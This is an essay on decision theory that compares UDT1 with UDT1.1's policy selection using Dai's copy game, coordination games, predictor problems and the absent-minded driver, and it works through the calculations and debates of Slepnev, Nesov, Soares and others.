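Dai's game has one world program, which runs the agent once on 1 and once on 2. The four possible histories are AA, AB, BA and BB, with copy 1's answer written first. To score the answer A for copy 1, UDT1 has to divide its probability between AA and AB. The share it gives to AA is again q, which the formula doesn't determine. To score "A on 1, B on 2", UDT1.1 needs only M(f, AB) = 1, which anyone can check by running the world program with that mapping. UDT1.1 doesn't have to work out how one output bears on the other, because each option specifies both.

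In Dai's repair, copy 1 receives its number but scores the four mappings without using it, getting 0, 10, 10 and 0. It picks the earlier of the two best mappings on its list, "A on 1, B on 2", then looks up its own number and answers A. Copy 2 makes the same list, picks the same mapping, looks up 2 and answers B, so each copy gets 10.

Ranking policies by updated beliefs would give the same answers, so this success doesn't depend on using the prior. Both copies certainly exist, so a copy that learns its number finds out which one it is but can't rule out any history. In the lamp example, by contrast, the result depended heavily on the prior and not at all on ranking whole policies.

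As in the prisoner's dilemma, though, ranking policies solves the problem only with a logical hypothetical. If copy 1 ranks policies by their causal effects after the copying, both policies that assign A to copy 1 score 10(1 − q), both that assign B to copy 1 score 10q, and the earlier tie returns. Copy 1 succeeds only if it treats the policy it picks as the policy of every copy.

### The tie that remains

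Two policies in the table tie for best, so UDT1.1 also has to break a tie. It can do this safely because both copies compare the same four policies with the same scores, and any fixed rule, such as "take the first", leads both to the same policy. When the copies rank answers instead, using the same rule makes them give the same answer, so they fail.

The tie-breaking rule must not depend on the copy's own number, though. If each copy breaks ties in favour of the policy under which it answers A, copy 1 picks "A on 1, B on 2", copy 2 picks "B on 1, A on 2", and both answer A. If each copy picks one of the two best policies at random, their answers differ only half the time and the average payoff falls to 5. Copies can also fail if they list the policies in different orders.

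Some of the people who discussed the game with Dai said that an agent that ranks single answers can win it by ordinary expected utility maximisation, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. "Answer A if your number is odd and B if it is even" would work. Dai replied that nobody doubts there is a right answer. He wanted to know whether an algorithm that must also handle every other decision problem could find it by considering logical correlation alone. His reply seems right. The odd-and-even rule is itself a policy, and in a game that rewards matching answers it would lose whenever the copies faced a tie. Something has to select the rule that suits the game, and UDT1.1 does this explicitly.

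Tie-breaking matters more here than in an ordinary choice between two equally good options, where the agent can pick either. Each copy can choose a good policy, and the two policies can still combine to yield nothing. Slepnev regards tie-breaking as a technical assumption that every decision theory makes, which slightly understates its importance.

A small change to the payoffs removes the tie. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* describes a variant in which both players prefer one of the two successful outcomes. For example, if "A on 1, B on 2" is worth 12 and the reverse is still worth 10, there is a single best policy, and UDT1.1 finds it without a tie-breaking rule.

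UDT1 can solve this variant by ranking single answers if the copies have the right beliefs about each other's outputs, though Slepnev says it still can't. If each copy assigns equal probability to the other's two answers, copy 1 scores A at ½ × 12 = 6 and B at ½ × 10 = 5, so it answers A. Copy 2 scores B at 6 and A at 5, so it answers B, and both get 12. They also get 12 if each is certain that the outputs are opposite. They fail if each is certain that the outputs are equal, because every answer then scores 0.

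### Stable but inferior

In Dai's original game, the copies fail when they give the same answer. If both answer A, either would have gained by switching alone, so "both answer A" is not a Nash equilibrium. The two successful policies are the only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Other games have stable but bad equilibria, even when all the players want the same thing.

LessWrong gives an example with a coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. A simulation also determines what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices disagree. The same payoffs work for two copies, one shown heads and the other tails:

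| | Other takes $10 | Other takes $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Take $10 | 10 | 0 |
| Take $20 | 0 | 20 |

Let t be the probability that the other copy takes $20, independently of what this one does. Taking $20 has an expected payoff of 20t and taking $10 has an expected payoff of 10(1 − t), so $20 is better only when t is above one third. A program that starts with t at 0.2 compares 4 with 8 and takes $10. The other copy does the same, and each gets the $10 it chose. Neither would have gained by switching alone, so the result would not reveal the mistake. UDT1.1 compares the four policies, which are worth 10, 0, 0 and 20, and picks $20 on both sides of the coin.

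This is the usual difference between a local and a global optimum. A policy is *locally* optimal if changing the action it assigns to any one observation would not improve it, and *globally* optimal if no other policy is better. When all players have the same utility function, a global optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by leaving the best available outcome. But a Nash equilibrium need not be a global optimum, as the $10 equilibrium shows. An agent that varies one output at a time can recognise a local optimum but can't tell whether changing two outputs at once would do better.

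The next table summarizes what each copy actually receives in Dai's game, in the variant that pays 12 or 10, and in the coin game, if both copies rank single actions using the belief in the left column. Ties go to the first option, A or $10.

| Belief about the other copy | Must differ, 10 | Must differ, 12 or 10 | Must match, 20 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either option equally likely | 0 | 12 | 20 |
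| First option with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always the same option | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always the opposite option | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| (Policies ranked instead) | 10 | 12 | 20 |

No belief in the table leads the copies to the right answers in Dai's game, and none could as long as both copies hold it and break ties the same way. The belief that copies always do the same thing, which was useful in the prisoner's dilemma, works in one of the table's three columns.

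Because a global optimum is an equilibrium, Slepnev also concludes that if everyone in a game has the same utility function, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the highest expected utility available. A player could therefore adopt UDT unilaterally, without first proving that the others are copies. For games between people, he suggests following the simplest equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and sticking to it however one's beliefs change during play. He thinks people could use this rule, whereas ordinary UDT would need detailed theorems about other people's minds.

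A commenter objected that doing one's part in the best plan may be a mistake if the other players have settled on something else. In the coin game, a player who takes $20 gets nothing if the other is certain to take $10. Slepnev accepted that a player is "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, which is a weaker claim than that the player doesn't need the assumption, and admitted that he kept changing his mind about the idea. An equilibrium guarantees that nobody gains by deviating alone, but not that the others are playing it. The word "simplest" also brings back the need for a shared rule for breaking ties. Two strangers playing Dai's game might both think of "A on 1, B on 2" because it puts the letters and numbers in the same order, but less familiar labels would give them little basis for choosing the same plan.

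### Two games with buttons

The commenter thought the fix in UDT1.1 was a way to choose between equilibria. Slepnev disagreed and described two games to separate the two issues. In both games, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each has buttons numbered 1 and 2.

In the matching game, both players win $100 if they both press button 1 and $200 if they both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. The game has two equilibria, and Slepnev says that UDT1 can reach the better one.

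In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of the two players which button to press, and the buttons may differ. If both obey, both win 500. If only one obeys, both win 100. If neither obeys, they get nothing. The game has one equilibrium, and Slepnev says that UDT1 can't reach it.

The second claim is surprising because obeying dominates disobeying for Alice. If Bob obeys, she gets 500 by obeying and 100 by disobeying. If he disobeys, she gets 100 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. The commenter made this point and asked whether the difficulty was supposed to be that Alice might think her obeying would make Bob less likely to obey.

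Even that belief would not normally stop her. Suppose both know in advance that the experimenter will tell Alice to press 1 and Bob to press 2. Let v be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice obeys, and w the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Then

obeying scores 500v + 100(1 − v) = 100 + 400v

disobeying scores 100w

Obeying is worth at least 100 and disobeying at most 100. The two are equal only if v is 0 and w is 1, which means Bob is certain to do the opposite of what Alice does. With any other probabilities, an agent that ranks single actions obeys.

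Slepnev answered that he had a different version of UDT1 in mind, one that uses proofs instead of probabilities. When it receives observation X, it searches for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe X take this action, the utility is such-and-such". UDT1.1 searches for provable statements about what follows if all its instances use a certain mapping. In the obedience game, a UDT1 player told to press button 1 can't prove that the utility is 500 if everyone told to press 1 complies, because the utility also depends on a player who was told to press 2. UDT1.1 can easily prove that the mapping "press whatever they tell you" yields 500.

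So the failure is specific to a rather strict form of this proof-based version. The rules of the game imply that obeying yields at least 100 and disobeying at most 100. A proof-based agent that could use such bounds could prove that obeying is never worse, even without knowing what the other player will do. Slepnev allows that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 may blur once probabilities replace proofs, and says that the only way to find out is to formalise the mathematical intuition. The obedience game is therefore weak evidence that agents need to rank policies. Dai's game is much better evidence, because neither answer dominates the other and both have the same bounds, at least 0 and at most 10.

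UDT1 may also fail the matching game. If Alice and Bob are copies with exactly the same input, it is easy to prove that pressing 2 yields 200, since everyone with that input presses the same button. But an input includes everything the agent perceives, so if one room is blue and the other green, the inputs differ and this proof no longer works, even though the colour doesn't affect the payoffs. UDT1.1 doesn't need the proof, because it considers the whole mapping "press 2 in a blue room and 2 in a green one". The commenter had a related worry that UDT1 gets the matching game right only by assuming a link between the players, and has no mechanism that would reliably lead it to conclude that one exists.

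### Whether a better intuition would save UDT1

UDT1's formula leaves M open, so perhaps the fault lies in the beliefs that Dai supplied and not in ranking actions. McAllister argued this in a forum discussion with Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the theory. McAllister proposed an M that is certain of the following:

| | If it answers A | If it answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | AB, worth 10 | BB, worth 0 |
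| Copy 2 expects | AA, worth 0 | AB, worth 10 |

Under the unmodified UDT1 formula, copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and both get 10. The expectations are also sensible. Since copy 2 answers B, the history would have been BB if someone had changed copy 1's answer to B.

Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had worked out the right strategies and then written them into M. Anyone could use the same method to "prove" that a UDT1 agent gets any problem right, or to build one that always makes the worst possible choice.

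McAllister's reply was more interesting than the original proposal. It laid down three conditions on M, none of which mentions what the copies ought to do:

- M is certain which history would follow from each output.
- The agent actually receives the utility that M leads it to expect.
- If someone altered a single output and left the rest of the program alone, the result would be the history that M assigns to the altered output.

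McAllister then went through the cases one at a time and found that only two versions of M satisfy all three conditions. The copies end up at AB under one version and at BA under the other, and both outcomes win.

The third condition requires each copy's expectations to be correct with the other copy's actual answer held fixed. Each copy then picks the best reply to what the other does, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's game, every equilibrium without randomising happens to be a global optimum, so the conditions guarantee one. In the coin game they don't. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the other copy taking $10. Each copy takes $10 and receives the $10 it expected. If someone had changed one copy's choice to $20, that copy would have received nothing, as M implies. All three conditions hold, but the copies get half of what they could have had. McAllister wasn't optimistic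 that the approach would generalise, and the coin game supports this view.

Even in Dai's game, two versions of M pass, and something has to choose between them. McAllister left this choice to whoever builds the agent, who could use alphabetical order. Nesov objected that nobody gets to pick what M outputs in a particular game. On his view, M is a general algorithm that estimates what would follow from each output, and it improves with more resources. If the problem gives no grounds for certainty about the other copy, M's estimates should reflect that uncertainty.

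Nesov, however, thought Dai's verdict on UDT1 wrongly assumed symmetry. Copy 1 will actually give only one answer, and supposing that it gives the other is inconsistent, so "if S(1) is A then S(2) is B" can hold without its mirror image holding. The inputs 1 and 2 are also different objects, and an agent with limited resources may find some things easier to prove about one than the other. M might therefore be slightly biased toward one side, which could be enough to decide the game. Dai replied that he saw nothing in UDT1 that would treat the two cases differently.

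A lean in M could decide the game, but only if M leans towards A for one number and towards B for the other. If M instead makes both copies think that the other probably answers A, both answer B. Implementation details might produce the right lean by luck, but nothing in UDT1 ensures it. A builder can ensure it by picking one of McAllister's two winning versions of M, but then the builder, rather than the agent, has chosen the policy that determines what each copy answers to its number.

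### Does "the same answer" mean anything?

Another objection is to the idea of equal outputs itself. Suppose both copies know that the labels on copy 2's keyboard are swapped, so that the key marked A sends the answer B. They now win by pressing keys with the same label. A program that believes copies always press the same key expects 10 from either key, breaks the tie alphabetically, and wins. With the ordinary keyboard it was certain to lose. Only the labels on two keys have changed, and in standard game theory renaming a player's options never matters.

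The objection is sound for copies that have different numbers. "S(1) equals S(2)" is a statement about the names of two outputs, and there is no reason to expect the names to match when the inputs differ. The objection has less force against cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the copies have the same input. A program run twice on the same input emits the same string both times, whatever anyone calls that string.

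Swapping the labels doesn't hurt UDT1.1, because it doesn't need to assume that outputs are equal. The scores of the four policies change from 0, 10, 10 and 0 to 10, 0, 0 and 10, and it still picks a policy worth 10. If it breaks ties alphabetically, the labels can affect which of the two best policies it picks, but the copies still score 10 as long as both use the same list.

Numbering the copies lets them reliably give different answers. Suppose instead that they have no numbers and are identical in every respect they can perceive. There is then one observation and two deterministic policies, "answer A" and "answer B". If the game rewards matching answers, both policies earn 10. If it rewards different answers, both earn 0, and ranking policies is no better than ranking actions. The copies can then do better only by randomising. If each answers A with probability a, they differ with probability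 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half, so they average at most 5. If Omega has also copied their random number generators, they get 0 whatever they do.

Computer scientists who design networks of identical machines treat these as separate problems. In *agreement*, the machines must settle on one value, and in *symmetry breaking*, they must behave differently. A standard method of symmetry breaking works for copies if they have independent coins and may talk, which Dai's rules forbid. Each copy tosses its coin n times, reads the results as a binary number, and sends that number to the other. The copy with the lower number answers A and the other answers B. If the numbers are equal, each answers at random. With ten tosses, the answers differ with probability above 99.9%. The coin tosses create a difference that both copies can observe and one shared policy can use, as Omega did in the original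 game.

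## The same problem with one agent: amnesia and prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that ranks policies, but they write in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory* that the difference between the two versions "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas so far as we can tell". Dai's game fits this claim because it has two copies in it.

Where the published formula sets only the output for the agent's actual observation, the preferred version sets a variable for the whole policy, with an arrow from it to the output at each observation:

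π* = the policy π that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

The agent then looks up its observation x and performs π*(x).

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic called FDT a downgrade from UDT1.1 because the printed formula lacks Dai's repair, and said the remark about multi-agent dilemmas was wrong. The first complaint is a little unfair, since the footnotes endorse the repair. Rob Bensinger also recalls, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, that "FDT" originally meant roughly "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory", which would include UDT1.1. The second complaint is more interesting, and one can check it with a version of the problem that has only one agent.

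### The red room and the blue room

A commenter in the same discussion described one problem in three forms. Each has two buttons, A and B, and a prize of $100.

- **Two people.** One wakes up in a red room and the other in a blue room, and each presses a button. If they press different buttons, both get $100.
- **Amnesia.** One person wakes up with amnesia on two consecutive days, once in a red room and once in a blue one. She gets $100 if she presses different buttons on the two days.
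- **Prediction.** One person wakes up in a room that is either red or blue. A predictor works out what she would press in a room of the other colour. She gets $100 if that differs from what she does press.

| Button in red | Button in blue | Two people (each gets) | Amnesia | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A | B | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | A | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | B | $0 | $0 | $0 |

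The last three columns are identical because the prize depends only on whether the two halves of the policy differ. The forms differ only in whether the second press comes from a person in another room, from the same person a day later, or from a predictor's calculation.

An agent that ranks single actions faces the same tie as in Dai's game in all three cases. If the woman with amnesia thinks she is equally likely to press either button on the other day, and she breaks ties alphabetically, she presses A on both days and gets nothing. If she ranks policies instead and breaks the tie between the two best in the same way, she presses A in the red room and B in the blue room.

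If her memory were intact, she would recall the first press on the second day and choose the other button. Ranking single actions would then be enough, because that memory would be part of her observation. Amnesia removes the one fact that would let her base the second press on the first.

The amnesia form is the cleanest counterexample to the footnote because it involves only one person, nobody predicts her, and a machine could pay out the prize. Ranking policies also requires the fewest additional assumptions in this form. Two strangers have little reason to expect that they will both rank policies, or that they will list them in the same order. The woman with amnesia is the same reasoner on both days, so she will pick the same policy twice unless her way of thinking changes overnight. In the prediction form, the value of a policy depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is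 right with probability 0.9, a policy with two different buttons is worth $90 and a policy with the same button twice is worth $10.

As in Dai's game, the agent doesn't have to score policies by the prior. This also holds, though less obviously, in the prediction form. Seeing red rules out waking in a blue room, but the prize in the red room still depends on the forecast about blue, so "A in red, B in blue" is worth $100 even after the update. The agent does need a logical hypothetical, though. The woman's decision on the first day leaves no trace that could affect her on the second, so the tie would return if she ranked policies by their causal effects.

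### A predictor who needs both answers

Another counterexample from the discussion has a stable bad outcome as well as a good one. An agent is about to learn a mathematical fact O, such as whether a huge number is prime. The answer is either 0 or 1, and the agent initially gives each a probability of one half. After learning the answer, it takes action 0 or action 1.

A predictor has the agent's source code but doesn't know O. It therefore makes two forecasts: p0, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p1, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility depends only on these forecasts:

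U = p0 − 100(p0 − p1)²

The first term rewards a high p0, and the second heavily penalises any gap between the forecasts. If the agent is deterministic and the forecasts are accurate, each forecast is either 0 or 1, so there are four cases:

| Action if O is 0 | Action if O is 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ranks policies takes action 1 whatever it learns, and gets 1. (A CDT agent that ranks actions after the forecasts is indifferent, because the action itself has no effect on anything it cares about.)

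Suppose instead that the agent uses FDT's published formula and expects to take action 0 at the other observation. If it learns that O is 0, it compares 0 for action 0 with −99 for action 1. If O is 1, it compares 0 with −100. It takes action 0 either way, so its expectation was correct, but it gets 0 when it could have had 1. An agent that expected to take action 1 at the other observation would have found the better policy by the same method.

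An agent that is unsure of its other output can do much worse than if it confidently expected the worse equilibrium. Suppose the agent thinks its other output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If O is 0, action 1 is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−99) = −49 and action 0 is worth −50, so it takes action 1. If O is 1, both actions are worth −49.5, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the lower number takes action 0. Its complete policy is then worth −99.

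The commenter called this a continuous coordination problem, and letting the agent randomise changes it. If p1 stays at 0, the best value of p0 is 0.005, which yields 0.005 − 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, so "action 0 in both cases" is no longer an equilibrium. The best p1 always equals p0, and the only pair of probabilities that cannot be improved by changing one of them is the pair in which both are 1. An agent that adjusted p0 and p1 in turn, correcting its beliefs about itself each time, would reach that pair in 200 rounds of half a percentage point each. But an agent that decides only once, expecting p1 to be 0, gets a value of only 0.0025. Ranking policies still selects the pair in which both are 1 in a single step.

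### Soares's weaker claim

Soares at first defended the footnote, saying he knew of no case that needed the repair without involving some sort of multi-agent coordination. He added that much of what he and others used to attribute to policy selection really comes from not updating on observations. This revises the emphasis of his earlier paper with Fallenstein, in which they presented policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights. The revision seems right, because the prior and the logical hypothetical accounted for the whole result in the example of the lamp with the forecaster.

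He concluded from the predictor example that the footnote was incorrect as written. He replaced it with the weaker claim that policy selection matters only in problems that one can transform into multi-agent problems, where "multi-agent" means that the agents must coordinate before they make their observations in order to win. This coordination is logical, so the agents don't have to meet. He sorts problems by asking whether all the instances of him would need to agree on a plan before observing, or whether each could work out what to do alone afterward.

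The first half of this claim is true of any problem with several observations, because one can rewrite any such problem as a game with one player per observation, all sharing one payoff. Even the plain lamp becomes a game between a player who sees red and a player who sees green. The claim's content therefore depends on what "requires the agents to coordinate" means. If it means that the agent must choose its outputs jointly, the claim is true by definition, because choosing a policy means choosing outputs jointly.

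A test that uses only payoffs makes the claim more specific. The test is whether, at each observation, one action is strictly better than the others regardless of what the agent would do at the remaining observations. If every observation has such an action, an agent that varies one output while holding the rest fixed will choose all of these actions, whatever it believes about itself. Together they form the best policy, because changing any other policy to these actions one at a time raises its value with each change.

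Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes this test. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the two possible outputs for a full box then come to:

"take only B" = $990,000 + $10q

"take both" = $10,010 + $990q

Changing q shifts the comparison by at most $980, too little to overturn the first output's lead of more than $979,000. Conversely, taking both boxes when B is empty gains $1,000 whenever that situation arises, whatever the agent would do with a full box. Each output can therefore be settled separately, even though the predictor has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "twin" of the agent in her mind. The outputs can't be settled separately in the problem with p0 and p1, or in the room problem, where the best button for red is whichever one the agent would not press in blue.

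Understood this way, Soares's weaker claim becomes a small theorem. If ranking policies does better than varying one output at a time, then at some observation the best action depends on what the agent would do at another, or ties with a rival action in some cases. The theorem separates the cases correctly, but it no longer depends on the number of agents. The word "requires" is also too strong, because an agent that happens to expect itself to take action 1 wins the problem with p0 and p1 without coordinating anything. Ranking policies matters there because the agent then succeeds whether or not it has that expectation.

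A need for coordination also isn't enough to make policies matter. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. A CDT agent never goes, because it doesn't think going today would cause its future selves to go. An FDT agent reasons that if this week's decision doesn't differ from next week's in any relevant way, going now means going later too, so it goes. The agent has to coordinate across weeks, but a single output determines what it does in all of them, as it did for copies that saw the same thing.

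This example depends on what counts as "relevant", though. An agent's observation includes the date, so each week has its own variable in FDT's published formula. If the agent changed only this week's variable, it would count the lost $1,000 and no gain in fitness, and would stay at home. To avoid this, it needs a graph that ignores the date or links the weeks in some other way. An agent that ranks policies can compare "go every week" with "skip every week" directly. The paper's statement that policies make no difference to its own cases therefore holds for the gym only if someone has first decided which differences between weeks to ignore.

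### Choosing what kind of agent to be

Soares's claim also takes a logical hypothetical for granted. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett rejects logical hypotheticals and defends *policy-based causal decision theory*, which ranks policies by their causal consequences. Under this theory, policies matter even in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing useful and has no other instances to coordinate with.

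Barnett's policies assign an action to every decision problem, and the description of each problem includes any observations. On this view, an agent that chooses to take one box also chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent that takes one box. The kind of agent it is causes the predictor's forecast, so changing the policy changes the forecast.

Barnett avoids FDT because it requires supposing that a function gives an output it logically can't give. He supposes instead that the agent had used a different procedure altogether, which is false but not contradictory. But the agent must then treat its own past character as something it can now choose, which many causal decision theorists will refuse to do. FDT and Barnett's theory both recommend taking one box. In FDT, the logical hypothetical already links the agent's choice to the prediction, so ranking policies adds nothing, whereas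 Barnett needs the policy to supply that link. Barnett's use of policies therefore doesn't refute Soares's claim, which is about what policy selection adds once the link is in place.

Barnett also answers the objection that an agent cannot choose its policy. A policy is only a collection of problems paired with actions, so an agent free to choose the action in each problem is, in effect, free to choose the policy. This answer is incomplete for the woman with amnesia, because pressing A in the red room only narrows her four policies to two, one worth nothing and the other $100. She is free to press either button on each day, and can still press A twice. To choose between the two remaining policies, she has to treat her reasoning in the red room as also settling what she does in the blue one.

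## The absent-minded driver and the group vote

The woman with amnesia could see whether her room was red or blue. Without the colours, she would observe the same thing on both days, and her policy would have a single entry for both decisions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known problem of this kind, in which an agent who reasons carefully at the moment of choice seems to have good reason to abandon the best policy.

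A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he can't randomise, he has two policies. "Leave" takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel, for 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He always knew he would reach an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to change his plan. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first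 exit, and he should continue after all.

Randomising improves his prospects. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a coin at each intersection gives 1.25.

Following earlier work by Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent can meet the same observation more than once in a single run. The woman with coloured rooms never does, so she gains nothing by flipping a coin. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a practical example where randomising helps. A company wants to learn what people like by recommending content on many phones,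 which can't communicate during the day. If every phone runs the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the company learns little, so it should have each phone randomise.

### Changing the plan on the road

Suppose the driver follows the best plan, p = 2/3. In 900 trips, he would reach the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times. So when he finds himself at an intersection, he assigns a probability of 3/5 to it being the first.

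He now reconsiders, and looks for the best probability p′ to use at both exits. From the first intersection, p′ is worth 4p′ − 3p′², as it was in the bar. From the second, it is worth p′ × 1 + (1 − p′) × 4 = 4 − 3p′. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p′ − 3p′²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p′)

which is highest at p′ = 1/3. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping 2/3 is worth 1.6, so he switches. But a driver who reasons like this at every intersection always continues with probability 1/3, and averages only 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

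He could notice that his new plan changes his credences. If he continues with probability 1/3, the chance that he is at the first intersection rises to 3/4, and the same calculation now gives p′ = 1/2. If he keeps repeating the process, his probability of continuing converges to 4/9, the only value he would not want to revise. That plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, which is still less than he could have had by ignoring the argument.

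The mistake is double counting. Of 900 trips under the original plan, 300 end at the first exit, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. The total payoff is 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. The figure of 1.6 is an average over the 1,500 visits to intersections. Looking ahead, the driver expects a total of 1,200 from the 900 first visits and 1,200 from the 600 second visits, but this is the same 1,200, because trips that end at the first exit earn nothing.

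The driver counts the benefit of leaving at the second exit twice, once for each place he might be, but counts the loss from leaving at the first exit only once. This biases the comparison towards leaving, whereas counting everything twice would not affect it.

### Choosing at one exit only

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection", so he should treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. He also knows that whatever reasoning persuades him here will persuade him there, so he should choose a probability that is a best reply to itself.

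If the driver's probability of continuing at the other intersection is fixed at 2/3, leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from the first intersection and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is therefore indifferent and has no reason to depart from his plan.

The tie is no accident. Imagine that he raises p by a tiny amount at both intersections. At the first, continuing instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3p. At the second, which he reaches with probability p, it costs him 3. The net effect, per unit of change, is

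(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

which is the slope of U(p). The driver's comparison at an intersection weighs the same two quantities in the same ratio, because his credences follow how often he visits each place. Wherever the plan is best, the slope is zero, and so he is indifferent.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this way of reasoning in their original paper, as one of several. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they object to treating it as the only correct one. Aumann and his co-authors had described control over the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious psychic process convinces a driver that a change of mind now won't be repeated, when he is about to face identical circumstances. This is a good question, and it also divides causal from logical hypotheticals in the prisoner's dilemma between copies.

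Gilboa models the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may have to act first. Their game has an equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always leaves and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2 because the agent who continues acts first half the time. The driver can't use this second equilibrium because, like copies without numbers, he has no way to give himself two different roles.

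Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a test meant to revive the paradox. A program at each intersection picks "continue" with some probability, and the driver can type Y to accept its choice or N to erase it. If he types N, a new program takes over from then on and continues with a different probability. If the old program's probability is 2/3 and the new one's is 1/3, a driver who assumes he typed Y at any earlier intersection expects a payoff of 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the only program whose driver would always type Y continues with probability 4/9.

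But in this version the driver is right to want N. A new program stays in place, so it carries information from one intersection to the next, which he could not do before. Suppose he types N at random a quarter of the time when he has the choice. On a quarter of his trips he installs the new program at the first intersection, which is worth 1. On half of his trips he reaches the second intersection with the old program, where his expected payoff is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 2 = 2.25. His average is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2.25 = 1.375, which beats 4/3, so the best plan uses the option that the test adds.

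### Matching the credence to the choice

A driver who thinks that his decision settles both exits can also avoid double counting if he changes how he spreads probability over the intersections. Instead of counting visits, he can split the probability of each possible trip equally among the intersections on that trip. Under the 2/3 plan, one third of trips have one intersection and two thirds have two, so the first intersection gets 1/3 + (2/3)/2 = 2/3.

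Philosophers call the first method *thirding* and the second *halving*. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with amnesia in between. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and halvers say 1/2.

The driver, having set out with p = 2/3, gets the following advice:

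| Credences | What his choice settles | Recommended probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Count visits | This exit only | Indifferent, so he can keep 2/3 |
| Count visits | Both exits | 1/3 |
| Split trips | This exit only | 1 |
| Split trips, recalculated for each option | Both exits | 2/3 |

In the last row, the driver splits the probability of a two-intersection trip equally between its intersections, then adds the halves because his choice applies at both. Each trip therefore counts once, and the sum is U(p). He has to redo the split for every p, since p affects which trips occur. If he fixed his credence at 2/3 and varied only the payoffs, he would get p = 5/12.

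Bets follow the same pattern. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a traveller who passes X and then ends at A half the time. Otherwise he reaches Y, and from there he is equally likely to end at B or C. At both X and Y, he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if he ends at C. The ticket is worth $25 at X and $50 at Y. A traveller who can't tell the two points apart should buy whenever he can, because he averages a profit of $5 per journey. Counting visits gives the right answer here because he pays for each ticket separately and each pays out separately.

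A halver, who gives heads a probability of one half at each decision, can lose money by evaluating bets one at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an agent who faces one decision after heads and two after tails, and who can each time take a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A single bet looks profitable to a halver, but taking it every time loses $2 on tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. The halver can avoid this loss by recognising that accepting now means accepting at every visit, and so counting the loss on tails as $2.

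### Best plans and local equilibria

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is an instance of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in any problem with a single forgetful agent, the agent cannot gain by departing from the best plan at just one visit. Jessica Taylor proves the same for a class of problems often discussed alongside updateless decision theory (UDT), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In these problems, the agent moves between states and chooses each action based only on what it currently sees. SIA, the self-indication assumption, here amounts to counting visits.

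A policy is locally optimal in Taylor's sense if every action it might take at an observation has the highest expected utility there, using those credences and holding all other choices fixed. The proof generalises the slope calculation for the driver. If a policy sometimes takes an action that is worse by this test, moving a little probability from that action to a better one changes the policy's value, to a first approximation, by the gain at each visit multiplied by the expected number of visits. This change is positive, so the original policy can't have been the best.

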